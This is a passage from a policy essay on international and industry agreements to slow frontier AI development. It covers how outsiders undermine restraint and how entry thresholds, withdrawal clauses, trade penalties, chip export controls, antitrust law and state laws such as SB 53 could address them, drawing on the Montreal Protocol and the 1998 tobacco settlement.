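Finke gives an example in which the NATO states and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and recommends that the agreement last five years. The cap does not stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. During the five years, a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If members cannot agree on them, they can extend the agreement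 by two years or end it.

A member can also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justify it. Finke chose the notice period by imagining an outsider that had been far behind but had obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when building started would be free to train a larger model by the time the outsider could start its run.

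A four-month notice period would be too long for an outsider such as F, which already has a data centre and is only three months behind. It might also be too long late in a pause. In Gan's model, a follower that restarts after two years catches a halted leader in 5.7 months. Even if the leader noticed the restart immediately, it would have less than two months between the end of the notice period and being caught.

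Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Outsiders can therefore weaken an agreement even if they never catch up, because members want to be able to leave if one does. Members might sometimes be able to leave even without the clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably be such a change.

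### Terms that tighten as others join

An agreement could have several thresholds instead of one, starting with mild terms and adding stricter ones as more developers join. In the six-developer example, A and B could start with audits, add a waiting period between models once members had 75 percent of computing power, and halt only when F had joined too. Amodei's three steps follow a similar order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also builds up to its full terms in stages.

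The earlier example of ten identical developers shows how an entry threshold could help. Suppose the developers restrain by ten units each once all ten have signed, which gives each of them 50. Until then, signatories follow the mild rule, under which each counts only two-ninths of the benefit its restraint brings to the other signatories. If nine sign, they restrain by about 2.8 units each and get 22.1 each, while the outsider gets 25.5. The outsider would get 50 if it signed too.

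If the tenth developer refused under an all-or-nothing clause, the other nine would gain 32 each by dropping the clause and applying the strict terms among themselves. Under the graduated agreement, they would gain only about 19, so the tenth developer has more reason to believe the others will keep to the rule.

Under the graduated agreement, however, the tenth developer loses less by refusing. It would refuse if it thought the nine were more than 44 percent likely to apply the strict terms without it, compared with 56 percent under the all-or-nothing clause. The graduated agreement is safer if one developer may never sign, because the other nine still get more than twice what they would get with no agreement.

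### Suspending restraint when an outsider comes close

A suspension clause lifts restraint when an outsider gets within a set distance of the frontier. Suppose signatories A and B halt while non-signatory C is nine months behind, and the halt ends when independent testers find C within three months. If C closes the gap by one month every month, the halt lasts six months. If C closes it half as fast, the halt lasts a year. A fixed end date would not adjust to C's speed.

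The clause works badly if C can hide its progress. If C keeps each new model secret for six months, testers will conclude that C is three months behind when it is really three months ahead. The clause also gives C a reason to be secretive, because A and B will stay halted as long as C seems far behind.

Signatories could monitor chips, construction and electricity use instead of waiting for a model. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent of China's chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes China has signed and the two governments control the supply of new chips. A non-signatory with its own chip factories could hide far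 more.

Gan's follower catches up in far less than a decade, because it only has to reach the level where the leader stopped, and it advances slowly after that. If a real outsider behaved like this follower, signatories could wait until it had caught up, or even moved slightly ahead, before lifting their halt. Waiting would be too risky if the outsider had as much computing power as the signatories.

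The clause can also fail in the opposite way, if a member that wants to leave uses an outsider as an excuse. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a party's "supreme interests". The United States left in 2002. As Finke recounts, George W. Bush said the treaty stopped the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", both threats from outside the treaty. The concern may have been sincere, but the withdrawal terms were so broad that Russia could hardly have shown that they had not been met.

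Kimi K3 would have given an AI company a similar opportunity. With a three-month trigger, the halt would have been suspended on Fedasiuk's view that China had caught up, but not on Mowshowitz's estimate that it was at least four months behind. A member could also cause a suspension by publishing the weights of its best model, because every outsider able to run them would reach that model's level at once.

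A drafter could make such excuses harder to use by leaving the decision to independent testers and not counting any progress that came from a member's own weights or chips. The clause could also lift only the halt and keep audits and embedded evaluators in place, so that a member would gain less from triggering it. OpenAI's framework has a similar limit, which requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's.

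Requiring strong evidence guards against excuses but delays members' response to a secret project. As a compromise, members could prepare a training run on reasonable suspicion but start it only when testers confirm that the outsider is close. This would shorten their response by the time that preparation takes, but it would also leave every member better prepared to cheat.

### What published proposals require

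Most proposals for conditional pauses depend on how dangerous a model is and don't specify how many developers must join. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause when one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous model. According to Lawfare, work on similar models resumes once they meet set safety thresholds. The Seoul commitments also depend on risk alone and, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, do not bind competitors that did not join.

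The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made a proposal of this type in August 2026. It suggests setting risk thresholds for AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. If a lab exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP wants to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, but its proposed rule does not depend on how many others follow it.

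Adding an entry threshold to a pause among companies could create an antitrust problem. According to Lawfare, American antitrust law poses little risk to a lab that pauses on its own, because the law targets agreements between competitors. A formal pact to pause carries much more risk, because its members promise to supply less. A promise to pause only if enough rivals do the same would probably be closer to a pact.

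The employee pledge does have an entry threshold. Its signatories would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. Their names would stay secret until the pledge took effect, so nobody would risk their job by signing alone. The author leaves N and K open, and asks whether Western researchers would take part if the Chinese labs were left out.

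Requiring N signatures at each of seven labs gives the staff of every lab a veto. If each lab had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 21 percent. Leaving out the less enthusiastic labs would improve those odds but could defeat the purpose. One commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The pledge may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because a walkout by human researchers would then slow a lab less.

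Plan A effectively has a threshold of two named states. In the scenario, the United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Most other countries join within the year, according to Hamamoto, but Alexander considers their membership not strictly necessary because they can do little with AI by themselves. The plan requires each side to be confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. This is a standard for detecting cheating and does not set the share of world computing power that the deal must cover.

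| Proposal | Who must join | What triggers restraint | How restraint ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing*, 2023 | no threshold | a model shows dangerous capabilities | developers meet safety thresholds |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | no threshold | a company cannot keep risks below its own limits | the company brings risks below them |
| Employee pledge, May 2026 | N employees at each of seven suggested labs; N left open | enough employees sign | after at least K months; K left open |
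| Plan A, July 2026 | the United States and China; no percentage | the two governments make a deal | regulators loosen limits gradually from 2040 |
| Finke, July 2026 | assumes NATO states and China; no threshold | the agreement takes effect | after 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension; members can leave with 4 months' notice |
| IFP, August 2026 | no threshold | automated research exceeds a risk threshold | not specified |

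Plan A is also vague about how its members would make decisions after joining. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and bargain until they agree. A reply on behalf of the plan's authors says they chose this loose structure after debating it, and would welcome a better one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that inspections cannot explain why either state would keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power changed.

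Plan A relies mainly on giving members a lot to lose if they leave. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily take them over. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. Finke wants a member to be able to leave in four months. Much of this difference arises because Plan A treats every country except the United States and China as too weak to matter, while Finke allows for an outsider that could catch up.

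## Trade limits, payments and laws aimed at outsiders

Entry thresholds and suspension clauses protect signatories from an outsider but do little to change its behavior. Signatories could change that behavior, and so disprove the fourth premise of the argument that outsiders block restraint, by penalizing the outsider for staying out, paying it to join, or getting a government to bind it by law.

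In the ten-developer example, a developer that leaves a full agreement gains 31.5, so the penalties for staying out would have to total at least that much. If the nine others share the work equally, each must be able to inflict a loss of 3.5. The same penalty from each signatory would also help a small agreement grow. When five developers have signed, a sixth loses 7.5 by joining but avoids penalties of 17.5. The remaining developers would therefore join one by one until all ten had signed, provided that the signatories lose little by imposing the penalties.

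Payments look cheaper but are less stable. If a fourth developer joins three signatories, the three gain a total of 7.5, and the newcomer needs only 1.5 to be no worse off. If each of the three pays 0.5, each is left with 13.5 but would get 15.5 by leaving while the others stayed. The enlarged agreement therefore collapses unless the payers have bound themselves to remain. Barrett reaches the same conclusion in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* about treaties that countries must enforce themselves, finding that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation such treaties can sustain.

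### Montreal's trade rules and its fund

The Montreal Protocol combined penalties with payments. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, the first chemicals on the treaty's list, from non-members on 1 January 1990, and stop exporting them to non-members from 1993. The original 1987 wording, which UNEP also publishes, applied the export ban only to developing-country members, and an amendment extended it to all members.

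Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-members. They had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. Members never imposed this second ban, and Barrett notes that they never needed to, since the trade threat had worked and left nobody to punish.

A non-member could escape the trade bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway. A member that had not accepted a later limit on a chemical counted as a non-member for trade in that chemical. The bans therefore depended on what a country did, and they extended to new limits as the treaty grew stricter.

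Threats to restrict trade often fail because carrying them out hurts the countries that made them. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because banning imports also protected members against leakage. When Russia later threatened to break the treaty's limits, the other members hinted at restricting its trade, and Russia gave way.

Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, and many had more urgent problems. Barrett argues that sanctions are fair only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in the goal, and that paying the poorer countries' costs helped to make the trade threat fair. The Multilateral Fund has helped pay these costs since 1991 by financing projects, technical advice and training. Its budget was $160 million for the first three years and is $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

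The fund's 12 budgets add up to about $6.2 billion, although this counts some money twice. For example, $428.7 million of the current budget comes from contributions and other money due in the previous period, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*. The $6.2 billion total, spread over 36 years, is half of the $12.4 billion that The Next Web reports for private investment in Chinese AI. Paying AI developers cash to give up frontier development would cost far more than replacing refrigerants. It might be more practical for signatories to offer chips, safety methods or access to their models, since they already have these.

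### Trade rules or cheap substitutes

By 2000, 170 states had joined the Montreal Protocol, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). Researchers dispute how much of this success the trade rules explain, and Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) sets out both sides. Barrett holds that the trade rules solved the problem of enforcement. Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) estimated how governments' decisions to ratify influenced one another, and Dugoua cites it as evidence that the trade rules promoted full participation.

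The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, however, argued that American manufacturers had already begun to switch to safe alternatives, so the treaty was largely in their interest. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) similarly calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. If they are right, countries joined mainly because it cost them little, and the treaty offers little evidence about how to get an outsider with a lot to lose to join.

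Dugoua tested whether the substitutes were ready by tracking 14 chemicals that experts had identified as the best candidates. Few American patents or scientific articles mentioned them before 1987, and the numbers were not rising. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent, compared with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

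Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and that the rise became statistically significant two years later. This looks more like new research than the release of substitutes that firms had kept secret until the treaty created a market, which would probably have caused a burst of patents immediately after the signing.

Some early cuts were nevertheless cheap. Companies could recycle CFCs or waste less of them, and by 1988 American regulators had approved one substitute for fast-food packaging. But refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals that nobody had yet adapted for those uses. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut by 1998, and governments agreed to a complete ban only in the 1990 and 1992 amendments, when they knew more about the alternatives.

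Cheap early cuts help explain why the producing countries signed a modest treaty. The trade rules and the fund probably mattered more to countries that joined without a chemical industry that could profit from the change. The treaty also made later cuts cheaper by giving firms a reason to look for substitutes. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if it led developers to find safety methods that involve little loss of speed or performance, but nobody has a substitute for the capability research that a halt would stop.

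### What a tariff did in the climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked how large a trade penalty would have to be to stop free riding on climate policy. In such a club, members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus modeled 15 countries and regions, using four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no country or region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

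The calculation for the United States shows why. Suppose the carbon price is $25 a tonne and the other rich countries have joined:

| Tariff on non-members | US gain or loss inside the club | US gain or loss outside | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −$1.2 billion a year | +$7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Most of the tariff's effect comes from the $36.7 billion a year that the United States gains by taxing countries still outside. That gain would disappear if everyone joined. But the United States also avoids tariffs by joining. This is worth another $15.6 billion, which alone is more than the $8.2 billion it would save by free riding.

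The more the club demanded, the more pressure it needed:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all regions joined | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | a tariff of 3% secured all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | a tariff of 3% secured all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | a tariff of 5% secured nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | little gain except at the highest tariffs; some regions stayed out even at 10% |

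At medium tariffs, the club with the $100 carbon price led to a lower average carbon price worldwide than the club with the $50 price. Most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting emissions that much, and the tariff hurt them less when the club had few members. For AI, this suggests that modest pressure might bring outsiders into an agreement on audits, but a year-long halt would need much stronger pressure.

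Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because the treaty would change trade law to forbid it. A rival power might ignore such a rule. Tariffs are also poorly suited to AI, since customs officers cannot tax a model that people download for free. AI signatories can most easily withhold chips, but withholding a product costs its seller money, whereas a small tariff benefits the importing country. Nordhaus makes this point about European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise energy prices in Europe.

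### Cigarette makers outside the 1998 settlement

The American tobacco settlement is a closer match for a pact among companies, because its signatories openly feared losing sales to firms that had not signed. In November 1998, the four largest cigarette makers settled claims by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They accepted limits on advertising and agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years. They raised prices to cover the payments, so a small manufacturer outside the settlement could undersell them.

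The settlement rewarded smaller companies for joining early. Those that signed within 90 days could keep selling up to their 1998 market share, or 125 percent of their 1997 share if that was larger, without making the annual payments. More than 40 companies eventually joined.

The settlement's non-participating manufacturer adjustment also protected signatories against the companies that stayed out. If the signatories' combined market share fell more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and independent economists found that the settlement was a significant factor, their payments would fall by 3 percent for each further point. A state could keep its full payment by passing and diligently enforcing a law to offset the outsiders' cost advantage, which gave states a strong financial reason to police companies that hadn't signed.

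The states passed escrow laws that required a manufacturer to either join the settlement or deposit a sum for every cigarette it sold. Staying out remained legal but became more expensive. From 2007, the deposit was almost 1.9 cents per cigarette, or about 38 cents a pack, before an adjustment for inflation. The money would pay any future judgment against the company and would be returned after 25 years if no state had won one.

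A serious flaw in the first version of these laws let a company reclaim the part of its deposit in a state that exceeded that state's share of what the company would have paid under the settlement. A state entitled to 2 percent of the national payments could keep only about 2 percent of the deposit from a company that sold nowhere else. Outsiders concentrated their sales in a few states, and their market share grew from about 0.4 percent in 1997 to just over 8 percent in 2003. Almost all the states later removed the refund.

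The clause ignores the first two points of any loss, so a loss of eight points reduces the payments by 18 percent. For 2003 this came to about $1.1 billion. Economists appointed under the settlement concluded in 2006 that the settlement had been a significant factor in the loss. The companies and states then argued over which states had enforced their laws diligently. Many states settled that dispute. In September 2013, arbitrators ruled on the remaining 15 and found that nine had been diligent and six had not.

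An AI agreement could copy the main bargain of the tobacco settlement. Signatories would accept restraints, which they could relax if outsiders gained ground and the government had failed to act against them. This would give the government a reason to act. But a lab with a three-month lead would need a ruling within weeks, whereas the tobacco companies could wait ten years for one because only money was at stake.

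### Chips, cloud access and government purchases

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls resemble the Montreal Protocol's export ban, except that a country outside the Protocol could regain its trade by joining or by meeting the limits, while a Chinese lab that accepted every audit still could not buy the chips. The controls give outsiders no reason to join an agreement and only slow them down. Anthropic supports the controls for that purpose and hopes that tighter ones could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

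Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to induce states to regulate frontier AI. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. Governments could apply the same rule to companies at home, so that a start-up could not assemble a large stock of chips without accepting oversight. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59.

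There have been two main ways around chip controls. Smugglers have moved chips into China, and Anthropic mentions federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The licensing rule of 19 November, which has already unsettled Moonshot's plans, closes part of that gap.

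Bills in Congress would go further. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way of checking their location, and the Remote Access Security Act would add control over rented chips to the export statute itself. According to Anthropic, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale distillation is illegal. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

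American labs can also refuse to serve outsiders. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Outsiders can use proxies and shared accounts to get around such a refusal, but this takes time and money, and a lab that distils American models would have to keep doing it to get a steady supply of their outputs.

Government purchasing rules restrict the customer instead. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, and the proposed No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese models out of most federal agencies. These measures can cover open-weight models, because an agency can forbid its staff and contractors to run one, regardless of who hosts it. They do not apply to private businesses, and they cost the developer of an open-weight model little revenue.

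| Measure | Chinese labs | Open-weight models already published | New American entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | slow them, despite smuggling | no effect on existing copies | no effect |
| Licences for overseas cloud computing | slow labs that rent abroad | no effect on existing copies | no effect |
| Blocking access to American models | makes distillation harder | no effect on existing copies | little effect |
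| Bans on government purchases | cost them some sales | stop official use only | usually no effect |
| Chips only for developers under oversight | would reach them if chipmaking states cooperated | would reach large hosts | would reach them |

None of the measures now in force applies to a private user who has already downloaded an open-weight model. Most also do not apply to new American developers, which can buy chips freely and are not foreign adversaries.

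### The draft treaty's measures against non-members

The most complete set of measures aimed at outsiders is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about four times the upper limit to train Kimi K2 Thinking, so the ban would have covered that run.

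Only members could own or operate large numbers of AI chips. Sales of AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members would face a presumption of denial, and even sales of ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but buying chipmaking machines would require the consent of both leading powers, in case a country joined, built its own chip industry and then left.

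Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition and use its AI models over the internet. The notes to the draft suggest that members could withdraw both kinds of access. Allowing them at first leaves the coalition with a further penalty to impose later, and lets non-members benefit from AI without building data centres that could be used against the agreement.

If a country or company outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The same measures would apply to a country that had left the coalition. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and in that time hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Few governments would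 find this requirement attractive, but it directly addresses the risk that a member uses the pause to prepare and then leaves.

The draft could also restrict the largest open-weight models, though it would leave many smaller ones alone. It bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and counts memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, so anyone who wanted to hold the whole model in chip memory would need a monitored facility. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 takes up 375 gigabytes at the same compression, so it would fit easily. Sixteen H100s could also retrain an existing model up to the draft's limit for such work, 10²³ operations, in about 73 days.

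These measures depend on both China and the United States joining. Together they would have great influence over everyone else, whereas a coalition without China would be threatening to bomb the data centres of a nuclear power. The draft estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

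### Whether pressure strengthens outsiders

Pressure can backfire by persuading an outsider that it must never depend on the signatories again. If China is cut off from American chips, it has more reason to build its own, and once it has them, withholding chips no longer puts pressure on it. In 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with US export controls. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. They evidently valued independence enough to give up some computing power for it.

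Anthropic replies that China was already pursuing this independence, since its Made in China 2025 strategy and national chip investment fund began years before the controls. China still cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's own efforts.

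The reply is good evidence that the controls still hold China back, though it comes from a company that gains when Chinese competitors lack chips. It is weaker evidence about motives, because China may have wanted its own chip industry in 2015 and wanted it much more after 2022. Chinese labs can also adapt by improving their algorithms. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot replace computing power, because finding them takes many experiments, but Chinese labs short of chips have already found ways to run the attention mechanism with much less computing power.

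The objection matters more the longer the restraint has to last. If China needs many years to build a competitive supply chain, export controls can support a halt of one or two years even if they speed up that work. Under a treaty meant to last decades, the same controls could destroy the signatories' leverage halfway through. Conditional controls should provoke less resistance, since an outsider that can get chips by joining has less need to make its own. But Beijing would have to trust Washington to keep allowing chip sales after China joined, and years of unconditional controls make that trust harder to build.

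Threats also fail against governments that want something badly enough. According to the draft treaty's own notes, sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. A state that believed superintelligence would decide its survival might accept similar sanctions.

### Why labs cannot organise a boycott

So far the penalties have come from governments, but AI companies might want to impose their own, for example by agreeing with chipmakers and cloud providers not to supply a developer until it signs. This is legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include group boycotts, or joint refusals to deal with someone.

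Courts condemn the worst boycotts outright, without asking whether they had any benefits, and judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that outright condemnation generally suits boycotts in which firms with market power, or with exclusive control of something essential, cut a competitor off from what it needs to compete. Those firms typically also lack a plausible argument that the boycott makes the market more efficient.

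*Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941) is the leading case on boycotts with a sympathetic motive. The guild's members were dress designers angry at competitors who sold cheap copies of their designs. They refused to supply shops that stocked the copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Supreme Court held the scheme illegal and said the guild could not band together to stop the copying even if the copying was unlawful. American labs that jointly refused to deal with any cloud company hosting a distilled Chinese model would be organizing a similar boycott.

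A safety motive would not necessarily protect AI labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI labs would have to show that their agreement helped competition, perhaps by giving customers a reliable safety standard.

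Some kinds of exclusion carry less antitrust risk. In the *Northwest* case, a buying cooperative had expelled a member, and the Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or that the member needed it to compete. A club that shared testing tools among its members would be in a similar position if outsiders could build their own, but a club that controlled most of the world's AI chips would not. A 1982 statute also exempts many export agreements from the Sherman Act if they harm only foreign buyers, which might protect a joint refusal to sell to Chinese labs. That protection would be uncertain if the refusal also affected competition in the United States, and Chinese law might still apply.

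A company acting alone can usually refuse to deal with an outsider, as Anthropic did with Chinese-owned customers. Companies can also lobby together for a law. In the *Noerr* case (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws against their road haulage competitors. Congress can also order restrictions that labs are not allowed to arrange among themselves, which gives labs another reason to seek the government support that Amodei asks for.

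The tobacco companies benefited from the same rule. Small manufacturers sued over the escrow laws, saying the laws protected a cartel, but federal appeals courts upheld them. The complaint was partly right, since the laws did protect the signatories' prices. Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture applies to AI for the same reason. A law that stops outsiders from undermining safety can also stop them from competing.

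### Laws that need no consent

Domestic law can remove a developer's choice to stay out. Suppose six of the ten identical developers are American and Congress requires them to restrain themselves as much as six signatories would. Each gets 22, nearly twice what it would get as one of three voluntary signatories. Each would get 7.5 more by leaving, but the law would still bind it. The four foreign developers get 39.5 each and remain free riders.

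A company could move abroad to escape the law, but it would then need chips, staff and customers in its new country, and export controls could still apply to it there. A law therefore helps an agreement most when the important non-signatories are based in the country that passes it.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company's duties depend on how the law classifies it. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and only they can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

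New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Both laws are precedents for binding outsiders without their consent, but not for a slowdown, because neither limits how fast anyone may train a model.

The revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a new AI lab can do. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so Humans& could spend all of its $480 million on training and still have none. Safe Superintelligence said when it was founded that its first product would be safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it will have little revenue before it builds the system that lawmakers should worry about most. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab that first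 passes $500 million in 2027 will not count as large until 2028.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also leaves a gap. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a twenty-fifth of that computation, so the model would not have brought the company under the law even if California could enforce it against a company in Beijing. Because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, a developer could later match a model trained at the threshold while staying well below it, and the law would not apply.

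A federal law could close much of this gap by covering any developer that exceeds a computing threshold or whose models show dangerous capabilities in tests, whatever its revenue. Regulators would have to lower the computing threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring in more university groups and small firms that pose little danger. Capability tests would be more precise, but a regulator can run them only on models it knows about. Belfield's rule for chips would help with this, because a start-up has to obtain a large stock of chips before it has a dangerous model to test.
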